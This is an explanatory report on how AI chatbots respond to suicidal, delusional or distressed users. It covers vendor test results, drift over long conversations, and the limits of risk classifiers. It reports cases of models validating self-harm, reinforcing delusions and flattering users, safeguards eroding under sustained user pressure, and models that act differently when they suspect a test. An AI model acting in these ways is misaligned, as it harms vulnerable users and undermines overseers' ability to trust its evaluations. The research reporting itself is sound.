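For the single-turn test, Anthropic sends the model individual messages in seven languages and counts a reply as harmless if it does not help cause the harm. For the multi-turn test, its policy experts describe an imaginary user's personality, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

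| Model | Single-turn, no system prompt | Single-turn, Claude.ai prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, Claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.91% | 58% (±14) | 100% |

In tests on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 fails fewer than one in a hundred single messages and about four in ten whole conversations. Some of the gap arises because longer conversations offer more chances to fail. But if each reply failed independently 0.7% of the time, only about 13% of conversations with 20 replies would fail. The simulated users also press the model in ways a single message cannot, the multi-turn test has a stricter standard, and a model's behavior can drift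 as a conversation continues.

Most of the failures Anthropic describes are subtle. Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which implicitly validates it as a way of coping. It also sometimes confirmed a user's fears about seeking help, or slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. Each of these replies also discouraged self-harm and pointed the user toward human support. A friend trying to be understanding might make the same mistakes, and training a model to be empathetic may well encourage such mistakes.

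The company also found that Fable 5.1 asked directly about suicidal thoughts more often than the previous model did, and better distinguished them from urges to self-harm without wanting to die. It no longer promised users that calling a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services.

With the Claude.ai prompt, the model's failure rate in the multi-turn test fell from 40% to 6%. The trained model was the same in both tests, so it could already respond well in most of the conversations it had failed. Training had given it the ability, but not a strong enough tendency to use it without being told to. With the prompt, the model refused 0.45% of harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm, a small increase from 0%.

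A system prompt is also much easier to correct than a model. Anthropic's prompt tells the model to refer people with eating disorders to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, because the better-known NEDA line has closed. A model trained on years of web pages that recommend the closed line could easily send someone there. Changing a sentence in the prompt fixes this immediately in every conversation that includes the prompt.

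Other companies' products do not automatically include Claude.ai's system prompt. A homework app built on Claude, for example, might have a system prompt that covers only algebra and essay writing. If a student starts talking about suicide, the multi-turn score without a system prompt is probably a better guide to the app than the score for Claude.ai, though neither is a failure rate for real students. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards wherever users may be in distress. The makers of a homework app may not think this applies to them, even though Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

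Anthropic publishes its Claude.ai prompts, so developers can reuse the relevant wording. They would still have to test it in their own product, because other instructions, such as staying in character or keeping every reply under 50 words, could weaken its effect.

### When a new version gets worse

A company trains each new model for many purposes at once, and a model that improves at programming or science does not necessarily improve at responding to people in distress. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its three newest models responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of single requests involving clear risk, compared with 97.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Six months later, it found some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and its twin Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most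 of these by changing the Claude.ai system prompt and said it was working on a training fix for future models.

The September results for Fable 5.1 do not show that the fix worked. Without a system prompt, it passed 60% of the multi-turn conversations, compared with 58% for Fable 5 and 54% for Mythos 5. The margins of error are far larger than these differences. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so the four-point gap between them is presumably noise, and Fable 5.1's gains over them are of a similar size.

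Fable 5.1 seems to handle eating disorders worse than Fable 5. Without a system prompt, 95.69% of its replies to risky single messages were harmless, compared with 97.88% for Fable 5, so the share of harmful replies about doubled. The margins of error do not overlap, although Anthropic calls the two models comparable. The Claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's harmless share to 99.43%.

The multi-turn evidence on eating disorders comes from a review by Anthropic's experts, which has no published score. When users described bingeing or purging, Fable 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to volunteer personal calorie figures, which can become harmful targets. When users described restricting their food, it still tended to calculate such figures, usually to try to persuade them to eat more. It was also more likely than its predecessor to comment on a user's health from a photograph of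 their body.

The models released since then show no clear improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after Fable 5.1's, describes the model's mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, saw "noticeable slippage" on some of Anthropic's measures of harmlessness. He was not worried, because most of the scores were still very high and he suspected the model was often right and the grading rubric wrong. His remark covers harmful requests in general, so it is only weak evidence about how the model responds to people in crisis.

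A developer who switches to a newer model cannot assume that it is at least as safe for vulnerable users as the old one. The new model may be better at nearly everything customers notice but worse in the few conversations where a bad reply does the most harm.

### Does a larger model respond better?

Scores from OpenAI and Anthropic cannot be compared, because each company wrote its own tests and its own definition of a good reply. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026, JMIR Mental Health) tested five models from different companies on the same 2,046 messages, selected from 12 public datasets. Each model replied to every message three times, for a total of about 30,700 replies.

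The messages covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, drug problems and risky behavior. Psychosis and eating disorders had no category of their own. Each model received only the message, without a system prompt or earlier conversation. A language model acting as judge then rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with lived experience helped write. The researchers checked its ratings against those of human experts.

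OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-v3.2-exp very rarely gave harmful replies. OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-4-Scout and xAI's grok-4-fast gave them markedly more often. The study concludes that safety work matters more than a model's size or whether its weights are public.

The results fit that conclusion fairly well. DeepSeek and Meta both publish their models' weights, yet their models scored at opposite ends of the comparison. gpt-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, was among the best. Similarly, the highest of Anthropic's three December 2025 scores, 99.3%, was for Haiku 4.5, its smallest model of that generation.

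Even so, five models are too few to separate the effect of safety training from everything else that differs between them. OpenAI's two models differ in age as well as in training, and companies do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to isolate the cause. A better test would train copies of one model on different amounts of safety data and give every copy the same messages.

All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often misjudged the user's situation. Several were generally reliable when a person stated the crisis openly, which is also the easiest kind of message to write examples for.

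### Conversations outside the training

Training can make supportive replies the model's normal response to the kinds of distress that its developers have anticipated, and to messages that resemble them. The mathematics of reinforcement learning helps to explain why it leaves some failures behind. Suppose a model gives possible reply i with probability pᵢ, and the grader scores that reply rᵢ. In the simplest version of the method, each round of training changes the model's preference for the reply in proportion to

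pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the model's average score on that message. A reply that scores below average becomes less likely, but the correction is also proportional to pᵢ, so it shrinks as the bad reply becomes rarer. If the bad reply has a probability of 10%, it will turn up about 100 times in 1,000 practice replies. If the probability is one in 100,000, those 1,000 replies will probably not contain it even once, and the grader cannot penalize a reply it never sees.

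A failure can also be rare because the message that triggers it is rare. A model might respond badly nine times out of ten to one person's unusual description of a delusion, but training will not correct this directly unless the practice messages include that description or something close to it.

Developers look for messages that cause trouble and train the model on them. To check whether the training carries over to new cases, they can test the model on prompts from a source not used in training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used other models to write prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help, and half of the test prompts came from an attacking model that had not contributed to the training data. Astra still refused at high rates. This is good evidence that safety training can extend to new cases, but the prompts concerned biological threats, violence and cybersecurity rather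 than suicide or psychosis, and people in distress write differently from attacking models.

Good scores are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

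cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, adds a figure from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a review of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The audit looked for misconduct by the model in general and did not focus on users in crisis. But a simulated suicidal user written by another Claude model could be just as recognizable, and a real one would not be a simulation.

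Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution about its tests of whether the model stays within its instructions: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings." Similarly, passing every test conversation about suicide does not establish that a model will be reliable in other conversations about it.

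## Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

Most safety tests are short, but people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For instance, a chatbot might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should prevent.

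Two months later, OpenAI reported "over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations, which it based on real situations and chose because they were likely to go wrong. Its chart covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the number or length of the conversations, or whether the figure refers to conversations or replies. A rate of 95% per conversation would mean that one in 20 failed. The same rate per reply would mean that about 92% of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one failure, if failures are independent.

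### Accumulation and drift

A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail because it contains more replies (accumulation). Earlier messages can also make each new reply more likely to fail (drift).

If replies fail independently at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% over 50 replies and 26% over 300. Under this assumption, the total risk grows with the number of replies, but the 300th reply is no more likely to fail than the first.

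Drift raises the failure rate per reply. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 1% at the 300th. The chance of at least one failure in those 300 replies is then about 81%, compared with 26% if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

In practice, failures cluster in the same conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26% of first replies, 63% of second replies and 53% of third replies. If these failures had been independent, about 87% of the conversations would have contained at least one, but only 72% did. Clustering means fewer people get an unsafe reply, but those who get one are likely to get more.

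Drift is possible because the software sends the model the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies, with each new message. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so it soon lost the start of a conversation. Some newer models can take in more than a million tokens. Language models tend to continue the patterns in the text they receive, so a long run of agreeable replies makes another one more likely. Attackers exploit the same tendency by filling a prompt with examples of the behavior they want.

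A model's earlier replies can also make its later ones safer. Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of well-behaved and badly behaved components, in which good replies strengthen the well-behaved one. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a test conversation in which a model refused to be the user's soulmate and offered crisis contacts. It kept intervening as the delusion grew, and by the twelfth turn it was urging the user to call for help immediately.

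### Users who keep asking

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how replies change when a user keeps pursuing one harmful request. The study tested three models whose weights are public. A second copy of each model played the user, and Meta's Llama Guard labeled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every step and followed all the branches. For long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request.

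| Model and request | Safe at the 1st reply | Safe at the 6th reply | Safe at the 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of replies that were safe at that point in the conversation, so the decline cannot be explained by longer conversations having more chances to produce an unsafe reply. In every row, the share fell more between the first and sixth replies than over the next 45. A six-message test would therefore catch most of the decline, nearly all of which a one-message test would miss.

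Llama Guard tended to rate the simulated user's messages as safer later in the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history was a cause, rather than increased aggression from the user. The evidence is inconclusive because a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue the original request, and the experiment did not separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's earlier concessions.

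The experiment used only two requests, neither about suicide, and one automatic grader. The models are also small compared with those behind the main commercial chatbots. The results show that drift can be severe, but they are a poor guide to how severe it is for a suicidal person using ChatGPT.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) created 50 virtual patients with conditions such as panic disorder, addiction and paranoia, and had each one talk to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 for up to 20 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the patients' profiles, played the patients and judged the replies. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary, for instance by promising that nothing bad would happen, acting as the patient's therapist or endorsing a harmful belief.

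The chatbots crossed a boundary in 87% of conversations when the patient followed a script, on average at turn 9.2. When the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies and looked for weak points, the share was almost the same, at 88%, but the crossing came earlier, on average at turn 4.6.

These averages help to distinguish accumulation, in which every reply carries the same risk, from drift, in which the risk rises during the conversation. With a constant risk, a total of about 87% over 20 turns would imply a risk of roughly 10% per reply. The average breach would then have come at about turn 7. The scripted breaches came later, which is consistent with drift. However, the scripts also became more demanding, which could produce the same pattern without drift. The adaptive patients' earlier breaches suggest that a few well-aimed messages can be as effective as a long conversation at breaking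 safeguards.

About half of the breaches were false reassurance, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine. Encouraging suicide, which is much more serious, was rarer, so the 87% is not a rate of life-threatening failures. But reassurance can harm someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), because it relieves the anxiety only briefly and then the person needs to ask again.

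### The same message with a longer history

A cleaner way to measure drift is to keep the user's latest message the same and change only what came before it. Nicholls and colleagues did this using a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five other models the same test messages with no history, the first 50 turns, or all 116. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as accepting a delusion or helping Lee act on it, and separately for protective behavior.

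GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. It denied having emotions or consciousness when it had no history, but claimed to be an emerging mind when it had the full history. When Lee then hinted at suicide through a metaphor, it called what he was feeling "the threshold of a new beginning." Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier as the history grew. Grok 4.1 Fast changed less, but its score was already 1.65 with no history.

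Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective with the longer history. They treated Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. They often apologized for the earlier replies, which they took to be their own, before steering him away from the delusion. A long history therefore does not inevitably cause drift. But this was one history about one delusion, and the researchers collected only one reply to most combinations of model, message and history.

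*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that models failed to discourage self-harm more often when they were given more of a real conversation. The study used chat transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Current models answered the users' messages at many points in these transcripts, normally with at most 20 messages of history. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With another 350 earlier messages, they failed 41.1% of the time.

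Part of this rise could come from models copying the many bad replies already in the transcripts, mostly from GPT-4o. After the researchers adjusted for how often the same behavior had already appeared, every 100 additional messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm.

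GPT-5.4 drifted in this study, although the older GPT-5.2 Instant had become safer in Lee's conversation. These results may not conflict, because Lee is obviously ill by turn 116, when he believes he can edit reality, while the warning signs in a real transcript may be hard to spot among hundreds of ordinary messages. Moore and colleagues studied only 18 users, and their automatic judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time. They also caution that a newer model might never have led these conversations to the points they reached with GPT-4o.

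A longer conversation can also give a model more evidence that the user is ill without leading it to protect them. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated man who slowly becomes psychotic. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem within six days and largely kept to that view. Six models did not raise it until day 21 or later. Four others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did, and they became more emotionally supportive as he deteriorated.

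Two versions of GPT-5.1 raised the possibility on days 7 and 14 but never suggested he take a break from the chatbot. That may not have been a failure, because an isolated man might experience such advice as rejection. Each model went through the fixed script only once, so the exact days matter less than the differences between models.

### Kind replies that make things worse

A reply that would help most people can harm a vulnerable user. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone with mania who describes an exciting plan that leaves little time for sleep. The chatbot's enthusiasm encourages the user, and both the plan and the lack of sleep get worse. With psychosis, the same warmth can reinforce a belief that the neighbors are spying. With OCD, each reassurance brings relief, which makes the person more likely to ask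 for another.

The researchers built a testing system called SIM-VAIL to look for these loops. They made 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky or closeness with the chatbot. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in total. The researchers did not let the simulated users ask for instructions for self-harm or violence, so the chatbots could not pass simply by refusing such requests.

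On average, concerning behavior increased over the conversation, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed safe throughout, some deteriorated gradually, some went wrong just after the first turn, and some recovered. Newer chatbots were generally safer, except for the Grok models.

The SIM-VAIL conversations had at most 10 turns, and language models played the users and scored the replies. Conversations this short can show how a loop begins, but not what happens after 200 messages. SIM-VAIL mainly shows that the same style of reply can affect people differently. Training a chatbot to be warmer might help a lonely user and harm a manic one.

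Drift can also make a chatbot more distant. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees played suicidal clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over seven turns, each client revealed more risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants labeled 829 replies.

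By the seventh turn, the model was 16% as likely as at the first to invite the client to keep talking. But it was more likely to acknowledge the risk, and it nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help. A safety score based on those three behaviors would have stayed high or improved even as the invitations to keep talking became rarer. The study shows that drift can lead a model to leave out helpful responses as well as give harmful ones, though it covers a single model and other chatbots may behave differently.

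### Recovering after earlier mistakes

If some bad replies are inevitable, it matters whether a chatbot can recover from them. Anthropic tested this in December 2025 with a method called prefilling, in which newer models continued real conversations from partway through. Users had shared these conversations, about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, through the feedback button. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, and some were bad. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change direction.

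Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1, so training can greatly improve recovery. The 91% does not measure how often Opus 4.5 responds well in conversations it has conducted from the start, where it might have made fewer mistakes to recover from.

Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The 10% is therefore not directly comparable with the 91%. Even so, Anthropic concluded that all three models had significant room for improvement.

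The same models did well in fresh conversations where another Claude model tried to draw out sycophancy, scoring 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. A model may therefore rarely start flattering a user, yet be likely to continue once the conversation contains flattery.

Anthropic attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off with warmth. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which some users could find excessive, and reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Most people would probably prefer the friendlier model, but Haiku's bluntness might be safer for someone in a manic episode who has spent two hours hearing that their plan is brilliant.

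### Whether the remedies remove drift

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it answers a later request. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that record serious warning signs for use in later conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk.

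Unlike a full transcript, a summary can record that the user mentioned suicide last week without including a hundred agreeable replies for the model to imitate. Within one conversation, however, the full history usually remains and continues to influence later replies.

In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not publish the starting or final rates. If the 50% means that the share of safe responses grew by half, that share was at most 67% before the change, because a higher share would have ended above 100%. The tests used deliberately hard cases in which earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, so a starting share that low does not contradict the 95% that OpenAI reported for a different test in 2025.

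The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. That is good, but an error in a summary could carry over into a user's new conversation. The work also covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it might not help a person with a growing delusion who mentions none of these.

OpenAI also announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would switch conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In its own tests, OpenAI found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. But when Moore and colleagues increased GPT-5.4's reasoning, its rate of delusional replies fell by only 2.6 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

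Researchers have proposed more direct ways to stop drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its usual helpful character. In several test conversations, the model moved away from this pattern and began to reinforce delusions or encourage suicidal thoughts, sometimes without the user trying to cause this. When the researchers replayed the conversations and limited how far the activity could move from the pattern, the harmful behavior decreased. These were individual case studies, and a real user would have reacted differently to the improved replies.

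Another approach is to track the user instead of the model. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting replies to a running score of delusion-related language substantially weakened the spiral. A chatbot could use such a score to become more careful as a delusion grows, but only if the score detects it.

The simplest remedies shorten the conversation. By October 2025, ChatGPT was reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, but OpenAI has not published data on whether the reminders reduce failures. Users can dismiss the reminders and continue, and those who are manic or desperate may be especially likely to.

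A hard limit would have a more predictable effect. Suppose again that the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1% over 300 replies. If the software cleared the history every 30 replies, and the rate returned to 0.1% each time, the chance of at least one failure would fall from 81% to about 35%. Without any drift, it would still be 26%, because the person would receive 300 replies, each with a 0.1% chance of failure.

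Starting a new chat may not clear the history completely, because some chatbots store memories of earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that memory profiles tended to make models more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off reduced sycophancy substantially, but the failure rate was still about 30%. Clearing everything would also erase the user's earlier mention of suicide, unless something like a safety summary preserved it.

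Published evidence supports the claim that these remedies slow drift, but no published result shows that any of them eliminates it across different users, conditions and conversation lengths. Some models do resist drift in particular tests, and Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant even became safer as Lee's history grew. A limit can also work as designed and still fail the user. In the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation on day 30 instead of answering, when the simulated man was most unwell.

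## What filters can detect

After hundreds of agreeable messages, a chatbot may keep agreeing with a person who is now in danger. A classifier reads the same text but doesn't have to reply, so it can catch some signs of danger that the chatbot misses.

A classifier learns from examples labeled risky or harmless. It gives each new text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the company's software compares that score with a threshold. Suppose "I'm a burden to everyone and I don't want to be here anymore" scores 0.82. If the threshold is 0.5 for showing a helpline banner and 0.9 for staff review, the banner appears but nobody at the company sees the message.

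The company also has to decide how much text each score covers. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the chats of a Florida State University student who has pleaded not guilty to murder charges over a campus shooting. On the morning of the attack, he asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. Someone who wanted to avoid a crowd might ask the same thing, but he asked it after a series of questions about firearms and mass shootings. A classifier that scored each message alone would probably have rated that one low risk.

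*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a more thorough design for detecting one-sided emotional attachment to a chatbot. A large model, Claude Opus 4.1, evaluates every message and reply several times, using the whole conversation so far. This takes far more computing than a small classifier like the one that triggers Anthropic's crisis banner.

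### Why most flags can be wrong

Three numbers describe how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flags. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct.

If 0.15% of a million users are at risk, that is 1,500 people. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 1,425 of them and misses 75. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. About one in eight of its 11,410 flags is therefore correct.

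People not at risk outnumber people at risk by about 666 to 1. If a filter flags 95% of people at risk and 1% of everyone else, only about one flag in eight would be correct. For psychosis or mania, with a base rate of 0.07%, about one in 16 would be correct.

OpenAI accepts some false positives for this reason. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It gave no accuracy figures for its own detection systems, so the 95% and 99% above are assumptions.

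A test set can easily hide the problem. If half of the test conversations involved risk, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of studies that compare similar numbers of people with and without the outcome being predicted.

Scores can mislead in the same way. A score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples could mean a risk of only about 1% for a randomly chosen user.

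Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single flag. If flags were independent, the chance that a user was at risk would rise from 12.5% after one flagged message to about 93% after two. In practice they are often not independent, since a novelist working on a chapter about suicide could trigger many flags without being at risk.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more people at risk but also causes more false alarms. The table illustrates this with invented accuracy figures for one classifier and the same million users.

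| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 450 | about 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Medium | 95% | 99% | 75 | about 10,000 | 1 in 8 |
| Low | 99% | 95% | 15 | about 50,000 | 1 in 35 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 375 more people at risk, with about 24 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from medium to low finds only 60 more, with about 666 extra false alarms for each. Finding the last few people produces so many false alarms because their messages look so much like everyone else's.

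The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. Anthropic's classifier flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts, which seems reasonable when the result is a banner that a novelist can ignore. Staff review takes much more work. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, the medium threshold would produce about 13.7 million flags a week and still miss 90,000 people at risk. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would require more than 28,000 full-time staff.

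In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had failed to block some content they should have blocked. It said this usually happened because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing," and that it was adjusting its thresholds. If a dangerous reply scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.35 would block that reply, along with every harmless reply that scores between 0.35 and 0.5. Retraining the classifier to score the dangerous reply higher could block it while blocking fewer harmless ones. OpenAI did not say how many replies got through or estimate how many more false alarms the new thresholds would cause.

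### Filters that miss the same people

If two filters each miss 5% of people at risk, and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 0.25% of those people, or about four in 1,500.

Now suppose that 10% of people at risk only hint at it, through a private code, a joke or something they leave unsaid. Each filter catches everyone who speaks openly and half of those who hint, so each still misses 5% overall. Even if the filters miss people who hint independently of each other, together they miss a quarter of that group. That is 2.5% of everyone at risk, or about 38 people out of 1,500, which is ten times the earlier figure. If the filters miss exactly the same people, they miss 75, as many as one filter would miss alone.

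In general, if each filter misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

When m is 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the share from 0.25% to about 0.7%. The example with 38 people has a correlation of about 0.47.

The filters' errors are probably somewhat correlated, because the filters read the same text and may have learned from similar examples. The chatbot itself can also miss an indirect message, as happened in a few of the Ash conversations. In OpenAI's example, the sleepless driver who feels invincible sounds happy, so a suicide filter has little to detect.

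McGill University describes a similar failure in a test of Google's Gemini, where researchers posed as a user with subtle delusions. When the user finally announced a plan that would have alarmed anyone who had noticed the delusions, Gemini wished them "profound clarity." Another filter for open statements of suicidal intent would probably not have helped, but one that used different information, such as signs of psychosis or how long the user had gone without sleep, might have.

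Adding filters can also add false alarms. If two filters each have 99% specificity and either can raise a flag, up to 2% of people not at risk will be flagged, and the share of flags that are correct could fall from one in eight to about one in 14. Requiring both filters to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms if their errors on people not at risk were independent. But if their misses were independent too, the share of at-risk people missed would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

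### Whether better models remove the limit

A stronger model can detect risk that a weaker one misses. When a user expresses risk through slang, irony or a private code explained 200 messages earlier, the text still contains evidence of it, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra are better at using that evidence.

More computing can also reduce random errors. If a model judges the same conversation differently from one attempt to the next, averaging several attempts should make its judgment more reliable. But repeated scoring by one model is like stacking filters whose errors are highly correlated. If the model misunderstands the conversation in the same way every time, ten attempts will miss what one attempt missed.

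No model can recover information that the text does not contain. If a nurse and a suicidal person send the same question, even a perfect model could only predict what share of the people who send it are at risk, not identify which ones.

It is also hard to measure how many people hide their intentions, because someone who hides them well enough to deceive the classifier may also deceive the clinicians who label its test data. The classifier's measured sensitivity would then be too high.

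### Predicting a death and noticing distress

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to identify who will attempt suicide. In 2017, Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies and found that prediction had not improved in 50 years. *Suicide risk assessment* reports that any single risk factor did only slightly better than chance, but objects that a clinician would never rely on one or two factors alone.

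*Predicting Lifetime Suicide Attempts in a Community Sample of Adolescents* reports AUCs of 0.49 to 0.61 for predicting suicide attempts. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who has the outcome higher than a randomly chosen person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Statistical models that combine many factors rank people's risk better, but their predictions are still limited by the rarity of suicide. According to *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, a 2019 review by Belsher and colleagues found that most models had good overall accuracy, at least 0.80. Yet in most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide.

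Across 53 studies of machine-learning algorithms for predicting suicide risk, Spittal and colleagues found sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. They calculated that if flagged people had 10 times the average odds of suicide, only 0.1% of those flagged in the general population would die by suicide within a year. They concluded that the algorithms are no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment.

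More detailed data does not necessarily help much either. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* compared a simple model with a more complex one that used the detailed timing of events in patients' records. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit, the AUC rose only from 0.846 to 0.858. At a threshold that flagged the top 1% of scores, sensitivity rose from 16% to 18%.

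Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*. Of the 167 models they reviewed, researchers had tested only 14 on new populations, but they found that five of these predicted well. The two teams disagree partly because they judge usefulness differently. Seyedsalehi and colleagues looked mainly at whether models rank people correctly by risk and estimate that risk accurately, while Spittal and colleagues emphasized how many flags are correct and how many cases a model misses. Clinicians have to decide who gets scarce treatment anyway, so a good ranking might improve on their judgment even if most people near the top would never attempt suicide.

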